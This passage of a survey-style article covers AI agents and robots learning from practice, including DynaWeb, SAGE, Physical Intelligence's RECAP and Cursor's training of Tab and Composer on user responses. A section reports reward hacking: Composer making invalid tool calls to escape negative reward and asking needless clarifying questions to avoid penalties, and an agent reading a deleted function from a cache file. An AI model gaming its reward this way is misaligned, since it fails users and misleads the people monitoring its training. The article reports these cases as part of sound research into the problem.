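*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how a page would respond, so that the agent can practice without using live sites. Given a text outline of the page and an action, the model describes what will change. The agent then continues from the predicted page, so a mistaken purchase has no real consequences.

An agent that practised only in simulation, on predicted pages, did worse than before, so Ding and colleagues replaced half of the simulated attempts with records of successful runs on real or self-hosted sites. With this mixture, an agent that had scored 15.8% on WebArena reached 31.0%. On live WebVoyager sites it reached 35.4%, compared with 28.6% when an untrained general-purpose model made the predictions.

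The simulator correctly predicted 97% of small changes, such as a menu opening. It had more trouble with whole new pages, which loaded in about 36% of steps, and roughly 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. If these errors occurred independently, about one simulated run in five would contain a completely wrong page within five steps, and almost half would within 15. This fits Ding and colleagues' observation that practice worked best with runs of four or five steps, while longer runs taught the agent about pages that didn't make sense.

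Five steps are too few for many real tasks. OpenWebRL's larger model averaged 11.5 steps per run on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop, counting both successful and failed runs. DynaWeb starts some simulated runs partway through a task, which lets the agent practise later stages, but the agent still can't practise a long task from beginning to end.

### SAGE: training a model to write skills

An agent can also use reinforcement learning to get better at keeping a skill library. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, a method that does this in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps. AppWorld's tasks are grouped into scenarios, each with three tasks that have similar instructions.

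SAGE trains the model on pairs of similar tasks. The agent writes functions while working on one task and can call them in the next. It earns a point for each task it completes, with two possible bonuses:

- The earlier attempt earns an extra point if both tasks succeed and the later one uses a function from it.
- The later attempt earns an extra point if it succeeds with the help of such a function.

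Two successes therefore earn one point each without reuse and two points each with reuse. The model learns to write functions that will be useful later, and a test on the original task can't measure that usefulness.

The researchers compared SAGE with ordinary GRPO, using the same base model.

| Method | Single tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
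| GRPO without a library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 3,613 |
| SAGE with its library emptied | 71.4% | 54.8% | 1,937 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 1,475 |

Emptying the library barely changed how many individual tasks the agent completed, but it lowered the share of scenarios it completed in full by 5.9 points. This suggests that most of the agent's ability to do the tasks was in its weights, and that the stored functions mostly saved work and made it more consistent across similar tasks.

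Before reinforcement learning, SAGE trained the model to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without those runs, the best version completed 55.3% of scenarios, only slightly more than ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that SAGE still did better than ordinary GRPO when both included this imitation training. However, this is evidence about reuse only among closely related tasks.

### Can agents practise enough on live websites?

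Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) that practice is harder to scale on websites than in programming. He writes that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. He thinks this helps explain why AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

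Private copies of websites are the most direct answer, and Patel accepts that they could work. Building them takes a lot of labour, but he expects this to change once AI can write faithful copies itself. The copies also need enough servers, because agents that share one can interfere with each other, for instance if one changes an order that another is checking, according to *WEBSERV* (2025), which describes a system for running the copies at scale. Using a model to predict web pages, as DynaWeb does, avoids both problems, but the predictions are reliable for only a few steps.

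OpenWebRL shows that training can work with much less repetition than Patel suggests. Its 54,000 attempts averaged about 25 per task, spread over many sites and several rounds of training. WebGym's system completed 1,800 attempts on live websites in half an hour by running many browsers at once. GRPO and similar methods can learn from a few attempts at each of many tasks, so neither system needed a thousand agents attempting the same checkout.

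Patel is still right that websites limit practice. WebGym keeps a list of sites that block access, and OpAgent discards attempts stopped by a login page or network failure. Both measures shift practice towards sites that allow it. Most of the tasks also involve finding information or, at most, filling a shopping cart. If an agent practised paying for an order 25 times, someone would have to cancel the purchases.

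His argument is stronger for work such as building a business or winning a court case. Each attempt may take months or years, and nobody can reset the world to see what a different decision would have done. Copies of websites don't help with that, and DynaWeb's simulator has difficulty predicting even the next page.

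## π*0.6: robots that learn from their own attempts

π*0.6 is a model that controls a pair of robot arms. Physical Intelligence, a US company, introduced it in November 2025 after training it first on demonstrations by people and then on the robots' own attempts to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Practice changed the model's weights, as it did in OpenWebRL. On espresso and the harder laundry, it more than doubled the number of jobs the robots finished per hour. But people labelled every attempt, reset the scene afterwards and often took over the controls to correct mistakes.

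### Why physical practice is harder

OpenWebRL could run up to 100 browsers at once and open a fresh one after a failure, but a robot that spills coffee needs someone to clean up before it can try again. Every attempt takes as long as the task itself, and failures wear out the machine. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) describes training a robot to plug in an Ethernet cable. In about the first 40 minutes of the experiment, the robot got five minutes of practice at the insertion itself.

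A robot's surroundings also keep changing while its model computes. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can take any amount of time between moves, but a robot that pauses before kicking a rolling ball will miss it. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) addresses this by separating the slow process of generating a movement from a faster one that adjusts the movement to what the robot sees.

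Success is also harder to detect. A program can check whether a test website holds the right reservation, but a person usually has to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), early robots practised grasping because a robot can detect for itself whether it is holding something.

Google ran the best-known of these grasping experiments. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) collected more than 800,000 attempts over two months, using 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. They trained a neural network to predict from camera images whether a movement would end in a successful grasp, and the robots used its predictions to correct their aim as they moved. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used about 580,000 attempts to train a robot that succeeded 96% of the time when picking up objects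 it had never seen. Both experiments used hundreds of thousands of attempts to teach one short skill. Physical Intelligence's robots made only about 600 to 1,900 attempts per task, because they started with a model that could already do much of what each task required.

### The starting model

π*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images, text and the robot's position and produces movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. Google's researchers took a language model that could interpret images and trained it to produce robot actions directly.

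_π*0.6_ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts from π0.6, an earlier model from the same company. π0.6 combines Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, and an "action expert" with another 860 million weights, which generates movements. The robot has two arms with grippers and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. Given an instruction such as "make me an espresso", the model writes the next step in words, for example "pick up the coffee cup". It then produces 50 sets of joint angles and gripper commands, covering the next second of movement. The robot usually carries out only the first part of this plan before the model replans from new images.

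The model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in which people remotely controlled many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's blog post _π*0.6_ (2025), which accompanied the paper, explains why copying demonstrations is not enough. A robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre ends up in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. A robot that only imitates also cannot become faster or more reliable than its teachers.

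### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

Amin and colleagues call their training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". After training the model on demonstrations of a task, they repeat three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.
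2. The researchers train a second model, the value function, to estimate from the camera images how far the robot is from finishing.
3. They use changes in this estimate to label each action as good or bad, then retrain the robot's model on the labelled actions.

The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. A robot 1,000 steps from success therefore has a value of −1,000, and one likely to fail has a much lower value. The value function learns to predict these values from recorded attempts. In one folding attempt, its estimate rose as the robot made progress and fell when it made a mistake.

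An action's advantage measures how much better things went than the value function expected:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Fifty steps take one second. Suppose the robot is reaching for a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and the value function estimates that it has 3,000 steps to go. One second later, there are three possibilities:

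- The robot has a good grip and the estimate is down to 2,900 steps. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because one second of work brought the robot two seconds closer to finishing.
- Everything went as expected and the estimate is 2,950 steps. The advantage is −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0.
- The robot gripped the portafilter at the wrong angle and the estimate is up to 3,200 steps. The advantage is −50 − 3,200 + 3,000 = −250.

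These numbers are made up, and the real system rescales its values to lie between −1 and 0, but the calculation works the same way. A bad grip may cause no visible trouble until the robot tries to push the portafilter into the machine. A good value function can still identify the grip as the mistake, since similar grips led to trouble in earlier attempts. OpenWebRL's method, GRPO, can't single out a mistake this way because it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage.

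The researchers then add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input and train the model to reproduce the action that followed. The model learns from both kinds of action, but its input always contains the positive label when the robot is working. Unlike methods such as GRPO, this approach doesn't require calculating how likely the model was to choose each action. That probability is hard to calculate because the action expert produces a movement by gradually refining random numbers.

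The cutoff between the labels can differ from zero. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. They lowered the share to about 10% for T-shirts and shorts because the robot already succeeded most of the time but was slow. They always labelled human corrections as positive, although they acknowledge that even experts don't correct mistakes consistently.

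To test RECAP's way of using the data, the researchers also trained models on the same attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts with two established reinforcement-learning methods, AWR and PPO. Both models folded far fewer items per hour than the one trained with RECAP, and both struggled to improve on the model trained only with demonstrations of the task.

### Espresso, boxes and laundry

The robots practised four main tasks, with a separate version of the model for each.

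| Task | Time limit | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

To make espresso, the robot had to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the portafilter into the machine, fetch a cup, extract the shot and serve it. Dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee counted as a failure. The varied laundry task included 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest.

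The fairest baseline is the same model after it had learned from demonstrations but before it practised. Compared with that baseline, practice more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Throughput for T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of practice. For boxes, it fell after the first round but reached about twice its original level after the second. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

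The company's blog post makes the stronger claim that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled. Since the final rate was above 90%, the earlier rate would have been below 50%, and failures would have fallen at least fivefold. That doesn't fit the paper's statement that failures fell by about half.

Amin and colleagues also tested how long the trained robots could keep working. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs suggest the robots were reliable enough for some real work, though the researchers didn't run the untrained versions for comparison.

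The main comparison also omits an important alternative, spending the same effort on more demonstrations. Experts stepped in during more than half of the espresso attempts, so part of the improvement may have come from extra teaching rather than the robot's own practice. For the box task, the amount of practice is unclear because the main text calls the 600 attempts per round autonomous, while the appendix calls them demonstrations.

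### What the robots learned without corrections

The test with T-shirts and shorts shows most clearly that the robots learned from their own attempts, because nobody corrected them during practice. Their success rate passed 90% after the first round of 300 attempts, and the second round mainly made them faster. By then they were nearly as fast as the experts, who found it hard to offer useful corrections.

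Another test seems to support the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. The researchers used RECAP to stop a robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down, and the final success rate was 97%. According to the main text, the robot learned this without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test.

Xu and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, found better evidence that a robot can discover something its teachers never showed it. Their method keeps the large model's weights fixed during practice and trains a much smaller network to adjust the robot's movements. They use the method only for the most delicate part of a task, such as pushing in a plug. After one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, the robots collected 15 minutes to five hours of practice data.

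Practice made the delicate part of each task up to three times faster and raised the success rate on a difficult screw-driving task from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug caught on the socket, the robot pressed and wiggled it into place, which no demonstrator had done. The robot also had some help from corrections. A version trained only on corrections succeeded about as often but was considerably slower. This fits Physical Intelligence's view that corrections fix large mistakes, while practice improves speed and fine control.

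People still chose the tasks, demonstrated them, reset the scene and decided which attempts had succeeded. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, people also decided when to hand control to the small network during training. The attempt was the only one of the four steps in acquiring a skill that the robots performed by themselves. The value function helped judge the attempts, but it learned to recognize success from human labels.

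Other researchers have reduced some of this work. *Physical AI* describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that predicts when a robot is about to fail and asks a person for help, less often as the robot improves. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training on the combined experience of 96 robots without new demonstrations or corrections, though operators still labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes. *VLRLA* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping a robot's recent attempts and rewards in the model's context. This improved the success rate in simulated and real tasks, but the robot still needs a reward signal for each attempt.

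### Pooling practice across robots

RECAP stops to retrain the model after each batch of attempts, whereas the system in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps updating one shared model while 16 two-armed robots work. The robots, from the company AGIBOT, practised eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and making tea. Some took three to five minutes. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, usually after a few hours of practice, and improved most on the longer tasks.

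This is probably the strongest result of 2026 for robots that learn as they work, because a single model reached that level on all eight tasks, whereas Physical Intelligence had trained a separate version for each. Again, people sometimes stepped in to help, and their corrections became part of the training data.

Adding robots speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. *Physical AI* reports that in tests of SOP, the system on which AGIBOT's method builds, one robot took about 174 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two took 127 and four took 72. The four robots used 288 robot-minutes in total, about two-thirds more than the single robot. For a company, the shorter wait may well be worth the extra robot time.

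### Taking a skill to another robot or place

Changes to a model's weights usually can't be copied into a different model, but records of its practice can be used to train one. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a new general-purpose model partly on attempts the specialised versions had made while practising. Each attempt came with information about its speed, quality and any mistakes, so the model could learn from poor attempts without imitating them when asked for good work. The single model matched the specialists at espresso, boxes and laundry, and was faster at boxes and varied laundry. A version trained without any data from robots working on their own did worse on every one of these tasks.

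Some skills also transferred to a different robot. Nearly all the laundry data came from small, light arms, and none came from the UR5e, a larger industrial robot. The new model still folded shirts on the UR5e with an 80% success rate. Ten expert operators, also using the UR5e to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The robot changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas people had tilted the smaller robot's grippers. But the training data included both demonstrations and practice, so the test doesn't show how much of the transferred skill came from practice.

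Results on unfamiliar tasks were generally between 60% and 80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar ones. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data, they can't say for certain which tasks the model has never seen. The company's best-known example of an unfamiliar task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the robot could do only with step-by-step spoken guidance or after further training based on that guidance. However, the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

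Robots still struggle in homes where they have not trained. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that humanoid robots from Figure, a Californian company, completed 56% of their trials in 30 such homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. When trained without a large collection of data on human behaviour, the same robots completed only 9%. They therefore learned to cope with new homes mostly by watching people rather than by practising in other homes.

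## Cursor: a coding assistant trained on its users' responses

Physical Intelligence needed people to mark every robot attempt as a success or a failure. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, gets similar information without separate labeling, because its users accept, delete or complain about its code as they work. The company turns these responses into rewards and uses them to update its models' weights, sometimes several times a day. This is learning from deployment, with customers' real work as the environment.

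Cursor has trained two models on its users' responses. Tab completes code as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the user's next change and may show it in the editor. The user can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, and the code doesn't always show what the user will do next, so a good model must sometimes suggest nothing.

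GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this in 2022. It combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, into a score. Below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor trained Tab itself to hold back. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

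0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward for showing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 0 | No difference |
| 40% | +0.15 | Show it |

A suggestion is therefore worth making when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.60 for acceptance and −0.40 for rejection would raise that threshold to 40%. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated, because it also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

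Nobody gives the model the value of p. Training adjusts the weights according to the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and J is the average reward. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ will choose action a in state s. For each user response, training finds the change in the weights that would make the model's action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, with an acceptance counting three times as much as a rejection.

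The formula holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and see how users respond before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most companies released a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79, of which users would accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. Tab therefore mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Making fewer suggestions would normally lead to slightly fewer acceptances, so the remaining suggestions may also have improved a little.

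Even a yes-or-no signal requires judgement about what counts as a no. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this training loop, built into a code editor plug-in called Continue. The plug-in reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so someone who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it would be counted as rejecting it.

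### Training Composer every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code, so its users respond to much larger pieces of work. Most of its training doesn't involve users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further, first on code and then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

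A simulated session can reproduce the user's computer fairly well, but it is harder to reproduce the user, who may give vague instructions, object to the result or change direction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor therefore also trains its model on real sessions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no important measure has got significantly worse. The new versions go to people who use the Auto setting, which lets Cursor choose the model.

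Jackson and colleagues don't disclose the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits the model makes. They also report two other measures of how users respond, whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures both when it compares versions of its harness. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. To measure satisfaction, a language model reads the user's replies, treating a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one. Heule and Katz don't say whether Composer's training uses the same measures.

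Cursor runs each version through several tests before release, including CursorBench, which it builds from its own engineers' sessions. Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, to get a realistic task with a known solution. The requests are short and often ambiguous, with a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines. Cursor then runs experiments with live users to find problems the tests miss, such as code that satisfies an automated grader but is worse to work with.

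Tasks from a private codebase should be less likely to appear in a model's training data, but they can still leak. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its codebase was accidentally included in the training data for Grok 4.5, a model it developed jointly with SpaceX's AI business. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

In a comparison with live users, real-time training changed Composer 1.5 as follows:

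| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. By comparison, the CursorBench score rose from 44.2% for Composer 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, after the further training on code and simulated tasks. A benchmark score can't be compared directly with a rate of kept edits, but the figures suggest that user responses refine a model whose main abilities come from other training. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates produced the gains.

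### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Reward hacking occurred here, as it did in OpenWebRL. Cursor found two cases in Composer, and both involved avoiding a penalty.

According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. These attempts could therefore never receive a negative reward, while training made valid calls less likely when they led to failure. As a result, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

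The other case was harder to notice because clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. Composer learned to ask them instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It came to ask far more questions than programmers needed, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but it doesn't give the new formula.

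The same incentive makes Tab work. Tab gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, so it learns to hold back when a suggestion would probably be wrong. Users lose little when it does, because they didn't ask for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for something, so Composer fails them if it does nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in front of real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Users may object to pointless questions, but their objections change the model only if the reward or the monitoring picks them up, and users can't object to faults they haven't noticed.

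A similar problem occurs in simulation. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many artificial tasks for that model as for Composer 2. In some, the agent had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. Once, instead of working out a deleted function's signature (the line that specifies its inputs and output), the agent recovered it from a leftover cache file.

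### Kept code is not always good code

All the reported gains come from the company's own measurements of its product. The posts give no margins of error, and outsiders can't repeat the training without the users' data. Independent benchmark scores wouldn't show how much this training helped, because they reflect everything that went into a model.

Independent research does help answer the narrower question of whether people's decisions to keep code are a good guide to its quality. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Overall, 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in users' saved changes. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code. But a program that scans for security flaws found about 3.8 times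 as many per line in vibe-coded changes as in code people wrote themselves.

People kept more of the agent's work in the sessions where that work was less safe. Baumann and colleagues note that people may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. Vibe coders may also work on different kinds of project, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent caused all the extra flaws. Still, a model rewarded for code that users keep could get more reward just because users check less.

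Users' habits are also changing. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of these sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If Cursor's users are changing in the same way, more code would survive even if the model stayed the same. Comparing two versions of the model on live users at the same time largely avoids this problem, but the reward would still become a weaker sign of quality.

Estimates of how long code survives also depend on the method of analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and analysed them in many defensible ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people changed code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only 3 did. Code from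 more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. Cursor's 2.28% gain would be easier to interpret if the company said which intervals it used and how it handled related edits.

Code can also last and still need more repairs. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman's team repeated the analysis on its own data, the bug-fix result depended on how the team classified the purpose of each change.

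*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an independent study of Cursor, compared open-source projects that adopted it with similar ones that hadn't yet done so. It found faster development in the short term but more complex code in the long term. The study concerns the whole product, not the effect of training on user responses. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and a reward based on that feedback would probably miss a long-term increase in complexity.

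Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. The agents would then have fewer responses to learn from, but each would be about a finished piece of work, which is easier to judge than a single edit.

### Learning from use in other products

AGIBOT's robots also update a shared model while they work, but people step in to correct them. SkillClaw learns from many users' sessions but changes written skills rather than the model's weights. Grok 4.5 learned from deployment more slowly. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering how programmers work with agents as well as existing software. The model can learn from past sessions this way without a new release every few hours, but nobody sees how users respond to one update before making the next.

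### Whose work trains the model

Tab and Composer can learn only from people whose data Cursor may use. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, as of June 2026, says the company doesn't train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and actions in the editor and use them to train its models. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and an administrator can prevent members from turning it off, according to Cursor's help pages. Individual users choose for themselves. One user, who wrote a guide for DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, allowed training by accident.

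These settings probably also affect what the models learn. If most teams keep the default, the rewards come largely from individuals, whose projects and standards may differ from those of a company with strict code review. Cursor is considering tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would address that difference but require those organisations to share their work.

People who agreed to training may also find their data used more widely than they expected. According to Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory in February 2026, data from users without Privacy Mode could be used to improve its features "but never for third-party training". That summer, Cursor and SpaceX's AI business jointly trained Grok 4.5 partly on Cursor data, before Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that its sale to SpaceX was complete. Joint training may or may not count as third-party training, depending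 on how one reads the promise. The announcement of Grok 4.5 doesn't identify which users' data went into the model, so it isn't evidence that Cursor ignored anyone's privacy settings.

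## What the cases share and where they differ

Cursor's users set the tasks and judge the results, whereas in Voyager a model does both. The table compares the cases on these and other points. Voyager and SIMA 2 have separate rows because they store their skills differently.

| Case | Environment | Who chooses the practice | Feedback | Where the skill stays | Evidence of transfer | Main failure |
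|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Minecraft, through a programming interface | A model | Game messages and a model as critic | Functions | Faster on four new tasks in a new world | Can't practise what the critic can't check |
| SIMA 2 | 3D games, from the screen | A model | A model's scores | Weights | Some success in games outside its training | Lower maths, coding and science scores |
| SkillWeaver | Websites | The agent's own model | A model as judge | Functions | Helped a weaker model on the same sites | Functions stop helping after a redesign |
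| Alita | The web and published code | The user's task | Whether the tool runs | Tools | Other agents used its tools, on the same questions | A tool can run and still be wrong |
| SKILL.md | Any computer task | The skill's author, or supplied practice tasks | Tests or human judgement | Text files and scripts | Helped many models, though not on every task | Mistakes stated as fact, and skills nobody opens |
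| ARC-AGI-3 | Puzzle games | The agent, within each game | The game's response | Context | Later levels of the same game | A lucky win can confirm a false rule |
| OpenWebRL | Live websites | Researchers | A model as judge | Weights | Higher scores on three benchmarks | Learning to satisfy a lax judge |
| π*0.6 | Kitchens, laundry and box assembly | People | Human labels and corrections | Weights | Practice records helped train a later model | Needs people to label attempts and reset scenes |
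| Cursor | Users' code | Users | Users' responses | Weights | None published | Avoiding penalties by doing less |

Most of the failures in the last column come from the feedback. For example, storing the skill differently would not have prevented Composer's needless questions or made OpenWebRL's judge less lenient.

### What each way of keeping a skill costs

People can read, correct and share a stored function, but its fixed steps may stop helping when the environment changes, as SkillWeaver's did after website redesigns. Li notes that libraries also become outdated when the model changes, since a procedure written for an older model may limit a newer one's performance.

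A model with changed weights reacts to whatever is on the screen instead of matching stored steps to the page, so its performance should decline more gradually as the page becomes less familiar. Consistent with this, practice raised the WebGym agent's score on websites it had never visited. The advantage over a skill library is likely but unmeasured, because nobody in these cases trained a model and built a skill library on the same sites, then tested both after redesigning the sites.

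Changing the weights is also expensive, and it can damage older abilities, as it did in SIMA 2. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, explains the damage by comparing models with brains. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and largely apart from one another, while the neocortex changes slowly. A neural network has only one set of weights, so new training alters the numbers that hold its older knowledge. The article calls this loss inevitable, but that is too strong because how much is lost depends on the training method.

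Learning within the context is the fastest method, since it needs no training run and no library. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't carry what it learned from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next.

Developers can combine these methods. An agent can work something out in its context and save it as a note, and its developers can later train the model on what the notes contain. Li calls this last step consolidation.

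### Is the agent learning, or just capable?

The table can't show which method works best, because the cases used different models on different tasks. In 2026 several groups built tests to directly compare methods for continual learning, which means improving over a sequence of tasks without losing earlier abilities.

Such a test has to separate learning from capability. Suppose two agents attempt the same six tasks, each scored out of 100. Each agent goes through the sequence twice, once keeping its experience and once with its memory wiped before every task. These scores are invented:

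| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, keeping its experience | 80 | 82 | 78 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent A, wiped each time | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent B, keeping its experience | 30 | 38 | 46 | 53 | 58 | 63 | 48 |
| Agent B, wiped each time | 30 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 30 |

Agent A does better on every task but has learned nothing. Agent B is still 17 points behind at the end, but its experience raises its score on the sixth task by 35 points. An ordinary benchmark would show only that A is far ahead. A is the better choice for a single job, but B might be better for hundreds of similar jobs.

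In an interview published by Snorkel AI, which helped build one of these tests, the speaker describes ordinary evaluation results as scattered around a mean and says learning should look like a rising curve. A rising curve alone doesn't show learning, because an agent with no memory will also improve if the tasks get easier. If the tasks get harder, an agent that is learning may appear to stand still. The wiped run is meant to remove the effect of changing difficulty, since both runs contain the same tasks.

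Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn the comparison into a formula. They call the difference between the two runs the gain, and divide it by the room the agent had to improve:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average when wiped) / (maximum score − average when wiped)

Agent B's gain is (48 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 26%, and Agent A's is zero. Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which replaces the agent's own wiped average with GPT-5.4's. Reward therefore depends on both capability and learning, while gain is meant to isolate learning.

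### Why simple task sequences mislead

The easiest way to build such a test is to give the agent the tasks from an existing benchmark one after another. But benchmark designers usually try to make tasks varied and independent, so the first task may contain nothing that helps with the second. In that case, the test can't show whether the agent's memory is good or bad.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *AgentCL* with tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning. They built "compositional" sequences, in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. For example, an agent might write a function that reads dates and later need it to count working days. They also built "naive" sequences, in which such reuse isn't guaranteed. There was little difference between memory designs on the naive sequences, but clearer differences on the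 compositional ones in how well each design learned new things.

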